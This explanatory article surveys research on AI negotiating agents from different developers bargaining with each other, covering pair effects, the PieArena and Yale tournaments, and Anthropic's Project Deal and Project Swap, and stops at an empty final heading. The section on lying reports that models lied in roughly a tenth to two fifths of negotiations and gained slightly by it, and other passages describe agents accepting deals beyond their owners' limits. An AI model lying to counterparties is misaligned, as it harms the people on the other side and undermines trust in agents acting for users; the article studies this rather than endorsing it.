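# How Language Models from Different Developers Argue and Negotiate with Each Other

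## What is being compared and how it is measured

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to reply to text with text. The company that trains a model is its developer. The best-known developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. A model becomes an agent when someone gives it a goal, instructions and the means to act, for instance to make an offer or set a price. Companies have begun to give agents work that people used to do with each other. For example, Walmart uses negotiating agents from the firm Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 2026).

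A buyer and a supplier may both negotiate through AI agents, with the buyer's agent running on a model from Google and the supplier's on one from OpenAI. Each firm may have tested its own agent, but quite possibly nobody, including the two developers, has tested the two together. Researchers have started to study such encounters by setting models from different developers against each other in bargaining, price competition, simulated crises and debates.

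### Why the models might differ, and why they might not

Developers choose different training texts, fine-tune their models (train them further on examples or ratings of good answers), and write their own rules for how a model should behave. Some of these differences show in which values the models prioritise. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models over 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. The answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases. Anthropic's Claude models leaned towards ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini towards emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok towards efficiency. The researchers built the requests to provoke disagreement, so the proportion doesn't show how often models diverge in everyday use.

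However, developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to name a tree, and 95% of the answers were "oak". When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models probably acquire this similarity in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies it. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a similar pattern in open-ended tasks and warns that combining models from several developers does not guarantee variety.

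So two rival models can share their default answers and still weigh competing goals differently. Neither fact settles how they will bargain.

### Dividing a surplus

In a made-up sale, a seller will not take less than 40 for a lamp, and a buyer will not pay more than 70. These limits are their reservation prices, and normally each side knows only its own. Any price between 40 and 70 leaves both at least as well off as no deal. The gap of 30 is the surplus, and the price determines how it is split. At a price of 60, the seller gets 20 of the 30, or two thirds, and the buyer gets 10.

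A buyer who pays 75 is 5 worse off than if it had walked away. An agent that accepts such a price has broken its instructions, which is a different failure from bargaining badly within them. If the buyer's limit were 35, there would be no surplus, and the right result would be no deal.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) include both kinds of case and separately measure whether an agent respects its limit, what share of the surplus it gets, and how often negotiations end in a deal. The deal rate depends on both agents, since a stubborn seller may close many sales with buyers who concede easily but hardly any with a buyer as stubborn as itself.

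### Same-model groups, mixed groups and round robins

In a same-model group, every participant runs the same model, a setup papers often call self-play or mirror-play. In a mixed group, the participants run models from different developers. Same-model groups are simpler to set up, and for some questions most of the evidence comes from them. Lee (2026) points out in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that research on collusion between pricing algorithms is based almost entirely on markets where every seller runs the same algorithm.

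A same-model result can hide the trait being studied. Two copies of a hard bargainer may split a surplus evenly, and so may two copies of a soft one, so an even split doesn't show what would happen if the hard one bargained with the soft one. Liang and Xu therefore advise firms to simulate the exact pairing before they delegate anything to it. Which other models are present can also matter outside bargaining. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in a simulated town behaved differently among other developers' models than among copies of themselves, though with only one run per condition.

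The best way to sort this out is a round robin, in which every model meets every other, ideally in both roles. Bergemann and colleagues had each of five models buy from and sell to all five, including itself. All 25 pairings haggled over the same 600 product listings, so differences between pairings cannot come from the goods.

### Splitting an outcome into its parts

Psychologists met the same problem with people. If one colleague trusts another, the first may be a trusting person, the second may be someone everybody trusts, or there may be something particular between the two. The social relations model, which Locke (2016), in *Social Relations Model*, traces to work by Kenny and La Voie in 1984, separates these possibilities. Applied to language models it reads:

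outcome(i, j) = average + effect of model i + effect of opponent j + pair effect(i, j)

The pair effect is the part of a result that isn't explained by how each model does on average against everyone. The table below uses invented numbers to show the percentage of the surplus that the seller gets when three models trade with each other and with themselves.

| | Buyer A | Buyer B | Buyer C | Seller's average |
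|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller A | 56 | 66 | 58 | 60 |
| Seller B | 42 | 46 | 62 | 50 |
| Seller C | 34 | 38 | 48 | 40 |
| Average against this buyer | 44 | 50 | 56 | 50 |

The overall average is 50. Model A is the best seller, averaging 10 points above that. Model C is the weakest buyer, and sellers average 56 against it, 6 points above the overall average. The predicted result when A sells to C is therefore 50 + 10 + 6 = 66. The actual result in the table is 58, so the pair effect is −8. When B sells to C, the prediction is 56 and the result is 62, a pair effect of +6. A firm selling to C would therefore get 4 points more with B, an average seller, than with A, the top-ranked one.

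Comparing two averages is a quick way to detect pair effects. If outcomes were purely additive, the average of "A sells to C" and "C sells to A" would equal the average of the two same-model results, because both averages include each model's selling effect and buying effect exactly once. Here the mixed average is (58 + 34) / 2 = 46 and the same-model average is (56 + 48) / 2 = 52, so the 6-point difference must come from pair effects. Lee uses the same kind of difference for whole markets, defining the "mixing effect" as the result of the mixed market minus the average of the same-model markets.

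Real data also contain noise, which ends up mostly in the pair effect. Models pick their words partly at random, so the same two agents can reach a different price each time they negotiate. Locke explains that one measurement per pair is not enough to distinguish a true pair effect from chance. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) found in five simple games that the share of detectable differences between models levelled off only at around 150 repeated runs. Many tournaments run far fewer. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), for example, ran six negotiations per scenario for each pairing and assignment of roles. That may be enough to rank models, because a ranking pools all of a model's matches, but it is weak evidence for a claim about one particular pair.

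Leaving out same-model pairings causes a smaller problem, because each model's average then comes from a different set of opponents. The best seller, for example, never has to face itself as a buyer. Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* describes the correction. In a worked example with six people, the first person's raw average is 1.3 above the overall average, and the corrected effect is 1.208.

Most leaderboards don't account for pair effects. The ranking formula of Zhu and colleagues predicts a result from the difference in the two models' skill, with corrections for who speaks first and for the role each plays. It treats anything specific to the pair as random variation. A single rating fails most clearly when results form a rock-paper-scissors pattern, which *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) analyses for Elo, the rating system used in chess. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always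 beats A, all three get the same rating, so Elo predicts even odds for every match even though each result is certain.

Pair effects need not be large. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that, in the cooperative card game Hanabi, teams mixing a strong and a weak model score between teams made up of only the strong model and teams made up of only the weak one. This is roughly what we would expect if the models' individual effects added up.

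### What else could explain a difference

If Google's model gets better terms than OpenAI's, the reason may be how Google trains its models, or the Google model tested may simply have been more capable. Developers sell their models in tiers, from a flagship down to small, cheap versions, and comparing one developer's flagship with another's budget model shows little about either developer. Liang and Xu therefore test three tiers from each of three developers. Lee tests the cheapest tier from each of four, which keeps the models roughly comparable in cost but leaves the flagships untested.

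Even at comparable tiers, one model per developer is a small sample. In the game of Chicken, where each player can swerve or dare the other to, Mammadli and colleagues found that a mid-sized version of IBM's Granite dared in 96% of rounds, while a smaller and a larger version never did. Someone who tested only the mid-sized version might have concluded that IBM trains reckless models. A single model can also distort an average over several developers. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reported a significant overall effect of the size of the stakes, but the effect disappeared when one model, Grok 4.20, was removed from the panel.

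The reasoning budget, meaning how much working-out a model may do before it answers, is hard to equalise because developers offer different controls. Lee could switch reasoning off for the models from Anthropic and DeepSeek, but could only turn it down to "minimal" for those from Google and OpenAI. Reasoning effort does not always affect the result. When Liang and Xu varied it for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the speed of bargaining changed but the division of the surplus did not.

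Prompt wording may matter more than any of this. Liang and Xu told each agent how much value a deal would lose with each round of delay. In their same-model negotiations, the experimental conditions explained only about 15% of the variation in how the agents split the deal, and that instruction accounted for 90% of the explained portion. Comparing models that were given different prompts is therefore a poor way to compare their developers.

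If one model always sells and the other always buys, it is unclear how much of the result comes from the model's skill and how much from its role. In the simulator of Bergemann and colleagues, for example, the seller posts the first price, which may pull later offers towards it.

Comparisons can also go out of date, because developers replace their models within months. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026), a study of how models behave in groups, ties its findings to the versions it tested. Liang and Xu, in a paper dated July 2026, used GPT-5.2 as OpenAI's flagship; by October, Parikh's panel included GPT-6.1. Liang and Xu expect developers' models to keep differing in how they divide a surplus, but they expect the particular shares and rankings to need checking again with each update. The same caution seems right for nearly every figure in this field.

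### Five behaviours and how to count them

Words like "deference" and "exploitation" suggest motives, but an experimenter can observe only what agents do, so the definitions that follow are based on agents' actions. Agents often write out their reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced the action, and Lee treats such text as description rather than evidence of mechanism.

Deference means that a model gives up its own position because another model holds a different one. This cause is hard to establish, since a model may change its answer merely on being asked again. A fair measure takes cases where two models disagree, finds how often one adopts the other's answer after seeing it, and subtracts how often it switches to that answer when asked again without seeing it. Influence over others is a separate quantity. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) measures how strongly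 an agent's neighbours align with its changes of belief, and cautions that low influence does not by itself identify a follower.

Convergence means that positions become more alike, regardless of which models changed their position. Zhang and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favours a value, and measure disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores across models. The models have converged if the standard deviation is lower at the end of a discussion than at the start. The starting value is needed because models that would have given the same answer anyway have not persuaded each other. Models can also converge on a wrong answer, so convergence is not enough in judged debate, where two models argue for opposing answers and a third party decides which is right.

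Escalation means that each side answers the other with a more hostile or more extreme move. Researchers can measure it by ranking the possible moves by severity before the experiment, then counting how often a reply is more severe than the move it answers. An agent that opens with the most extreme move and keeps using it is aggressive, but it has not escalated in this sense.

Rival sellers collude when they hold prices above the competitive level. The collusion is tacit if they do so without any agreement or message. The usual measure is the collusion index, which scales profits so that 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 is what a cartel would choose.

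Exploitation is the hardest of the five to separate from ordinary skill. Getting two thirds of a surplus is good bargaining, and the other side still gains from the deal. A stricter test counts the deals in which one side accepts a price beyond its own reservation price, such as when a buyer with a limit of 70 pays 75. Bergemann and colleagues record both how often a model breaks its own limit and how often its opponents break theirs when facing it. If a buyer overpays with every seller, the buyer is probably at fault, but if it overpays with only one seller over many runs, that is a pair effect.

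## Bargaining tournaments between models

### Business-school cases

PieArena is a negotiation tournament that Zhu and colleagues, most of them at Yale, adapted from cases in MBA courses. They began with 326 chat models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, and screened them partly by having each negotiate with a copy of itself. To pass, the copies had to walk away from a site purchase in which no price would benefit both sides, and reach a valid agreement on a job offer. The researchers also dropped near-identical versions and added some models released during the study. The final thirteen models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Baidu.

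The ranking was based on three cases. In *Service Quote*, the agents haggle over a price, so whatever one side gains the other loses. *Hire Talent* (a job offer) and *IP License* (a licensing contract in which some payments depend on a later approval) have several terms, so the agents can increase the total value of the deal. For example, if a candidate cares most about location and the employer cares most about salary, they gain more in total when each gives way on the term that matters less to it than when they meet halfway on everything. The agents exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds, and each knows only its own payoffs and what it would get if the talks failed. Across all its experiments, the project produced more than 25,000 negotiation transcripts.

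To turn results into scores, Zhu and colleagues take the share of the surplus that one side got and fit a single formula to all the negotiations at once:

expected share of model i against model j = logistic(skill of i − skill of j + first-speaker effect + role effect)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. Two equally skilled models with no other advantage should get half each. A skill lead of 0.4 raises the expected share to 60%, and a lead of 0.8 to 69%. Actual shares vary around the expected share, more widely in some cases than in others. The fitting procedure finds the skill values that make the observed shares most likely. Elo scores would depend on the order of the matches, and a ranking by wins and losses would count a 51–49 split the same as a 90–10 split.

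OpenAI's GPT-5 clearly led in the haggling case, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 lagged behind. In the cases with several terms, the leading models performed too similarly to rank. A model's developer did little to predict its rank, since OpenAI's o4-mini-high came eighth at haggling.

The researchers then repeated the tournament with extra steps around each model, one to track what the other side seemed to want and another to plan the next round. In the cases with several terms, this moved ERNIE 4.5 from twelfth place to seventh and xAI's Grok 3 mini from eleventh to eighth, while the strongest models gained little. So part of the weaker models' poor performance came from a missing planning step, which a firm using the model could add itself.

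A model can also do badly with a copy of itself and still compete well against other models. In a job-offer case, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 created, on average, 80% of the largest possible joint surplus, compared with 87% for pairs of MBA students and 96% for two copies of GPT-5. Yet Zhu and colleagues count Opus 4.5 among the frontier models in the ranking for cases with several terms.

The 167 sessions with people consist of 23 of those student pairs and 144 negotiations between a student and GPT-5. In a property sale where GPT-5 was always the buyer and a student the seller, GPT-5 took about 60% of the surplus. In a job-offer case with randomly assigned roles, students who had just been coached took 54%, a lead that could be due to chance.

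### Lying in negotiations

Zhu and colleagues also measured how often each model lied. They gave a language model transcripts that didn't identify the negotiating models and had it judge whether a negotiator had lied. They checked its judgments against those of a panel of other models and those of human annotators, but acknowledge that some bias may remain.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40%, GPT-5.2 about 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 32%. xAI's models had far lower rates, 16% for Grok 3 and 11% for Grok 4. These figures pool all three cases, but the rates varied widely with the kind of case. Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% in the cases with several terms and 50% in haggling over a price. For OpenAI's o4-mini-high, the rates were 6% and 47%. The researchers suggest that when price is the only term, most of the persuasion consists of claims that nobody can check, such as what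 a job costs or what another firm has quoted. Someone buying one of these systems would therefore learn more from its lie rate in the kind of negotiation they plan to use it for than from the pooled figure.

Lying had a small correlation with better results. A side that scored one standard deviation higher than its opponent on the lie measure got 1.9 percentage points more of the surplus on average. Grok 4 still had competitive results with one of the lowest rates of lying. The judge also scored each negotiator's reputation, and GPT-5.2 scored highest despite lying in about a third of cases.

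### Fifteen thousand sales among five models

In December 2026, Yale publicized an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) relayed the announcement, which did not name the models or the winner. The figures match the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues, most of them at Yale, had described in April, so the two are almost certainly the same study. The tournament is separate from PieArena and uses a different simulator, although GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash appear in both.

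The five models are OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek's V3. All date from 2025, so "leading" means leading when the work began. The tournament includes no models from Anthropic or xAI.

In each negotiation, a buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on the price of one item from Craigslist or Amazon. They could send messages, but only a formal offer was binding, so it was always clear what an agent had agreed to. Every pairing negotiated over 400 items with a surplus to divide and 200 with none. All five models got the same instructions, which included advice to open aggressively, make concessions gradually and walk away from a bad deal.

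OpenAI's o3 came first in both roles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second. The table shows the seller's percentage of the surplus in the sales that closed.

| | Buyer o3 | Buyer Gemini Pro | Buyer GPT-4.1 | Buyer DeepSeek | Buyer Gemini Flash | Seller's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller o3 | 68 | 71 | 80 | 78 | 88 | 77 |
| Seller Gemini Pro | 67 | 63 | 77 | 74 | 83 | 73 |
| Seller GPT-4.1 | 45 | 50 | 61 | 60 | 73 | 58 |
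| Seller Gemini Flash | 47 | 49 | 59 | 63 | 70 | 58 |
| Seller DeepSeek | 38 | 42 | 53 | 52 | 64 | 50 |
| Average against this buyer | 53 | 55 | 66 | 65 | 76 | 63 |

For the lamp in the previous section, with limits of 40 and 70, the extremes of this table mean that Gemini Flash would pay o3 about 66.50, while o3 would pay DeepSeek about 51.50.

Knowing a model's developer is almost no help in choosing a buying agent from this table, because the gaps within each developer's range are much larger than the gap between the two developers' best models. As buyers, o3 and Gemini Pro differ by 2 points, while o3 beats GPT-4.1 by 13 and Gemini Pro beats Gemini Flash by more than 20.

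Sellers did better than buyers overall, taking 63% on average. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the seller's right to name the first price. The way they set the limits may also have helped sellers. The seller's limit is always 60% to 90% of the lowest past price for the item, and both agents can look up the past prices. For a Craigslist item posted at 100, the simulator takes 50 as the lowest past price, which puts the seller's limit between 30 and 45. If the buyer's limit is 70, an even split means a price between 50 and 57.50, but the past prices run from 50 to 100. An agent that treats those prices as a guide to a fair deal will tend to favour the seller.

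### How much depends on the pair

Applying the decomposition from the previous section to these 25 results shows that the seller's model accounts for about 60% of the variation between pairings in how the surplus is divided, and the buyer's model for about 39%. Pair effects, including noise, account for only 1.5%. The largest pair effect appears when Gemini Pro sells to o3. The seller got 67% of the surplus, compared with the 73 + 53 − 63 = 63% predicted from the averages.

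Sellers got 63% of the surplus on average, whether they faced a different model or a copy of themselves. Someone who knows how well each of these five models buys and sells could predict how almost any two of them would split a surplus.

Whether two models close a deal at all is harder to predict. In negotiations with a surplus to divide, pair effects account for about a fifth of the variation in deal rates, and less than a fifth of that share is likely due to chance. As a buyer, DeepSeek closed 99% of its negotiations with GPT-4.1 but only 92% with o3, while Gemini Flash closed 85% with GPT-4.1 and 92% with o3. So a firm can't rank sellers by how reliably they close without knowing who the buyer is.

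These differences rarely change which model is the better choice, though. An agent's earnings per possible sale are its share of the surplus multiplied by its deal rate. On that measure, o3 was the best seller against all five buyers and the best buyer against four of the five sellers. Against the fifth seller, Gemini Pro, another copy of Gemini Pro earned 35% of the available surplus, compared with 33% for o3.

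PieArena ran too few negotiations per pairing to show whether the same holds there.

None of this shows that general capability makes a model a strong bargainer. The most direct evidence against a simple link comes from Zhu and colleagues, who checked whether models calculated correctly during the negotiations. GPT-5.2 did so every time and GPT-4.1 only 5% of the time, but Grok 3 achieved middling negotiation results with 15% accuracy. At least in cases like these, a model can evidently bargain passably despite frequent arithmetic errors.

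Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an earlier study with older models, in which buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2% more than in negotiations between equals. This figure is a percentage of the price, so it isn't comparable with the differences in the table, which look larger. If the whole surplus is only 5% of the price, a buyer who pays 2% more gives up two fifths of it.

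### Deals worse than no deal

Pair effects matter most when an agent accepts a price beyond its own limit. Each pairing included 200 negotiations with no surplus, where any deal would break at least one agent's limit. Agents were instructed to recall their limit and calculate their gain before deciding, and most usually did. Buyers broke their limits in at most 0.4% of these negotiations.

Sellers facing o3 did considerably worse. Bergemann and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of such negotiations, Gemini Flash in 9.5%, Gemini Pro in 3.5% and DeepSeek in 0.5%. A second copy of o3 never sold at a loss. Because o3 hardly ever broke its own limit, nearly all the losses fell on the other side.

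GPT-4.1 and both Gemini models made no loss-making sales to the other four buyers in 800 negotiations per seller. A firm that had tested GPT-4.1 as a seller against every buyer except o3 would have concluded that it was safe, and would then have lost money in about one in nine of these negotiations with o3. This is the tournament's clearest case of exploitation by the stricter test in the previous section.

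The common practice of testing a model against its own copy can miss failures that appear against other models. PieArena screened models for its tournament by checking whether each would walk away from a hopeless negotiation with its own copy. GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash both made the final thirteen, and both passed the same test perfectly in the 15,000 sales. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, since most of its few loss-making sales went to another copy of DeepSeek.

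How o3 caused the losses is less certain. Bergemann and colleagues point to its aggressive opening offers, but that explanation doesn't fit its behaviour as a buyer very well. In the negotiations with a surplus, o3's first counter-offer cut the asking price by 39% on average. Gemini Pro's cut it by 40%, yet Gemini Pro never induced a loss-making sale as a buyer. The only visible difference is that o3 raised its offers a little more slowly afterwards. The messages might explain more than the offers do, which could be tested by rerunning the same pairings without messages.

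Agents can break a limit even without a highly skilled opponent. In an example from Stanford HAI, an agent that was supposed to spend $500 on an iPhone negotiated the price down from about $1,000 and then bought the phone for $900.

### Opening offers and concessions

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its reservation price, while the other four models opened at around twice theirs. For the lamp with a reservation price of 40, that means asking about 122 instead of about 80. A Craigslist seller in this simulator who asks the posted price opens at 2.2 to 3.3 times its reservation price, so opening at three times is not especially high.

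After that high opening, o3 conceded quickly, so it still closed 96% of its sales. Bergemann and colleagues measure concessions by the share of its remaining room that an agent gives up in each round. As sellers, o3 gave up 55% and Gemini Flash 54%, yet Gemini Flash earned far less. The opening therefore seems to be the more important difference between the two.

The models' results also varied with how they bargained after the opening offer. Gemini Pro and GPT-4.1 opened at nearly the same multiple of their limits, yet Gemini Pro got 73% of the surplus and GPT-4.1 got 58%. Gemini Pro conceded more slowly, giving up 43% of its remaining room per round compared with 52%, and kept negotiating for about one round longer. But it also had the lowest deal rate of any seller, 92%. Conceding quickly did not help Gemini Flash close deals as a buyer. It gave up 67% of its remaining room per round and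 had both the smallest share of the surplus and the lowest deal rate among buyers. Five models are too few to separate the effects of these habits.

Bergemann and colleagues attribute o3's success to price discrimination, in which the seller uses successive offers to find out how much each buyer will pay and charges accordingly. They point out that o3 took 88% of the surplus from Gemini Flash but only 68% from a copy of itself. The full table weakens this explanation, because o3 stands out for how much it got from every buyer rather than for the gap between buyers. Every seller got more from Gemini Flash than from o3, and the gap was 25 points for DeepSeek, the weakest seller, and 21 for o3. A seller that treated all buyers alike would also show such a gap, because some buyers resist less.

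Other evidence also suggests that models adapt poorly to their opponents. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared four models with human negotiators, including in six scenarios where one side had more bargaining power. The people adjusted their offers to the situation and worked out the other side's position. The models opened at the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible and aimed for fixed points, regardless of their bargaining power. If that still holds for newer models, a strong opening may be more a habit than a response to the opponent. It would also help explain why the tournament found few effects specific to particular pairs of models, since agents that bargain the same way with everyone produce few such effects.

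Training can instill such habits. Bergemann and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, on transcripts of another model, DeepSeek-R1, bargaining with itself. Against GPT-4.1, Qwen's share of the surplus as a buyer rose from 23% to 45%, but its deal rate fell from 97% to 72%. As a seller, its share rose from 39% to 58%, but its deal rate fell from 97% to 49%. Averaged over all possible sales, including those where no deal was reached, the fine-tuned Qwen earned more than before as a buyer but less as a seller.

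The researchers then continued with reinforcement learning, in which a model negotiates repeatedly and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high reward. Deal rates rose back to 96% for buying and 99% for selling, but the gains in surplus disappeared. The researchers attribute this to a reward that did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and agreeing to a loss. A better reward might avoid the trade-off, since o3 achieved both a large share and a high deal rate. The same base model became a hard bargainer and then a soft one again within a single project, which is a reason not to treat either trait as a permanent mark of the model's developer.

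### What the words and the prompt add

In their supply-chain experiments, Liang and Xu removed the messages and let the agents exchange only numerical offers. The developers' flagship models still reached 98.3% efficiency, roughly the share of the available value that the two sides captured together, in an average of 3.23 rounds. The cheapest models finished sooner, in 2.81 rounds, but reached only 87.7% efficiency.

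Each developer's models also kept their characteristic way of dividing the surplus when they bargained without free-form messages. Liang and Xu conclude that the differences between developers lie partly in how models produce and assess numbers, and not only in how persuasively they write. But removing the messages did shift outcomes towards the buyer for OpenAI's cheapest and mid-tier models, and towards the seller for Google's mid-tier and flagship models. The other five models, including GPT-5.2, showed no detectable shift. A marketplace that banned free-form messages to make bargaining fairer would therefore help buyers with some models and sellers with others.

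*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of prompts, a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then held over 180,000 negotiations with each other. According to MIT Sloan, the university's business school, the entrants came from more than 40 countries, and their agents met in a round robin that ranged from simple sales to contracts with many terms. OpenAI provided access to its models for the competition, so we can learn about prompts from the results but very little about differences between developers.

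Warm agents, whose prompts led them to build a relationship with the other side, tended to get better outcomes, while aggressive agents more often ended without a deal. This is compatible with o3's success, because warmth concerns how an agent talks, while the figures on o3 describe the prices it offered. An agent can thank the other side for its patience and still ask for three times its limit. Gemini Flash did badly as a buyer because it conceded too quickly, and the figures don't show whether its messages were friendly. The weakness that MIT found in aggressive agents did not affect o3, which had the highest deal rate of the five models in both roles.

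The two findings would conflict only if warm wording made an agent concede more. Some of the PieArena results suggest such a link, because negotiators with better reputation scores than their opponents took slightly less of the surplus. But the judge may have given them good scores because they were generous. Researchers could settle this by fixing the sequence of offers and varying only the tone of the messages.

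It is still unclear how far a prompt can make up for a weaker model. Instructions about the cost of delay had a large effect in Liang and Xu's negotiations, and the planning steps in PieArena helped several weak models. But Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which Claude agents traded books for the company's employees, found that the choice of model affected the outcomes more than the instructions did. These results are compatible because each depends on the prompts and models compared. New information about payoffs can change an agent's best strategy, while an instruction to act tougher may change little more than its wording.

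## Markets in which agents trade for people

The agents in those tournaments bargained over listings, and no goods changed hands. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude negotiated for 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office for a week in December 2025. The agents sold the employees' own belongings, including a snowboard, a lab-grown ruby and a broken folding bike.

### One market, run four times

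Each employee first chatted with Claude for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for each agent and gave everyone $100 to spend. The market ran on Slack, an office messaging platform, where agents took turns in random order to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. Their owners could not step in. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

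Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent was equally likely to be Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants filled in a survey before learning which version counted (one of the all-Opus ones), and then they exchanged the goods.

The models were assigned at random, so differences between the people or their belongings can't easily explain the results. For the 44 items that sold in both mixed versions, once through an Opus agent and once through a Haiku agent, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Anthropic also analysed all 782 deals from the four versions together, estimating the effects of the seller's and buyer's models separately. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku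 buyer. These amounts are not trivial, since the median price was only $12. The average participant in the version that counted made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, and at that rate the two price effects would cost a Haiku user about $14.

The ruby sold for $65 through Opus and $35 through Haiku. Opus asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and then lowered its price. The same owner sold the broken bike to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. These sales show how a gap can arise, but both gaps are more than seven times the average.

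Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, a big difference given that participants averaged about five. But giving everyone Opus would not necessarily produce more trade, since an Opus agent that buys the ruby prevents a Haiku agent from buying it. The all-Opus version that counted produced 186 deals, slightly fewer than the average of 196 across the four versions.

The pairing of models may also matter, with Opus doing especially well against Haiku. The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that the buyer's model alone would predict. However, the two averages cover different items, and a few expensive ones could account for the difference. The analysis of all 782 deals can't show whether the pairing matters, because it only adds the seller's effect to the buyer's.

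### Why it matters that people did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents, both close to the midpoint of 4. Participants also ranked their results from the four versions. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 ranked their Haiku result higher.

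These results don't rule out a modest preference for Opus. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant by the usual test. The stakes were also low, and people may not look closely at a few dollars when their employer supplied the budget and the other party is a colleague. They might well notice a bad price for a car. Still, 17 of the 28 preferred Opus, and presumably more would have if the difference had been obvious.

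People's failure to notice the gap matters more than its size. The dollar figures depend on the goods and on two particular models, and they will change with each release. If owners realise that their agents sell too cheaply, they can switch to others, which gives developers a reason to compete on how well their agents bargain. Otherwise they will keep losing money, and even small losses add up over many sales.

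An ordinary user probably also couldn't tell that their agent had got them a worse deal. Someone who gets $38 for a broken bike may be happy with it. If they would have accepted $30, the deal left them better off, and they can reasonably call it fair. They can't see that another agent would have got $65. Participants in Project Deal saw the results of all four versions side by side before ranking them, but a real customer sees only one. To find out how good their agent is, customers would need somebody to run the same sale with several agents and publish the comparison, which is one argument for disclosure rules.

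Participants also could not make up for a weaker agent by asking it to be tough. Anthropic found no detectable effect of aggressive instructions on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who wanted an aggressive agent got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explained almost all of the difference. The evidence on instructions is weaker than the evidence on models because Anthropic assigned the models at random, while people chose their own instructions. Those who wanted a tough agent may have differed from the others in other ways too.

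### What an agent knows about its owner

One participant's agent bought them a snowboard identical to the one they already owned. The agent had evidently learned something about the participant's taste but not about their possessions.

Project Swap, the sequel from September 2026, measured how well agents knew the preferences of the people they traded for. Employees in six Anthropic offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books themselves, so that Anthropic could compare their order with the agent's. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. That may be true, but the agent still ordered about four pairs in ten incorrectly.

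According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. A stronger bargainer would not fix that, since it might still trade its owner's book for one that other traders value more but the owner doesn't want to read.

The previous section's finding that the model mattered more than the instructions comes from Anthropic re-running every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Project Swap is better evidence on this point than Project Deal because its researchers varied the instructions themselves.

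### What one developer's models cannot show

Every agent in Project Deal ran on Opus or Haiku, both Anthropic models, so no other developer's models took part. Anthropic describes Project Swap as "a miniature market of Claudes", so its re-runs most likely also compared Claude models with each other.

Comparing models from one developer helps isolate the effect of capability. The same company trains Opus and Haiku with similar methods and aims for similar conduct, so a difference between them is probably due to one being more capable. But neither project included another developer's models, so the results can't show whether the developer matters, or how a Claude agent would do against one running on Gemini.

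Agents might also treat copies or close relatives of themselves differently from other models. In Project Deal, an employee had told her agent to buy itself a present for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The seller's agent expressed delight at the balls "finding their way to a fellow Claude". If such recognition makes agents easier to bargain with, bargaining will be friendlier in an all-Claude market than in a mixed one. One anecdote can't establish this, but researchers could easily test it by telling agents, truthfully or not, which model the other side is running.

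Developers may also create differences on purpose. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, cites a *Financial Times* story reporting that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how an agent should pursue its client's interests while respecting the other side. Another developer could balance these aims differently, and two equally capable agents might then get different prices because one company had decided that its agents should press harder.

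### Choosing the first offer

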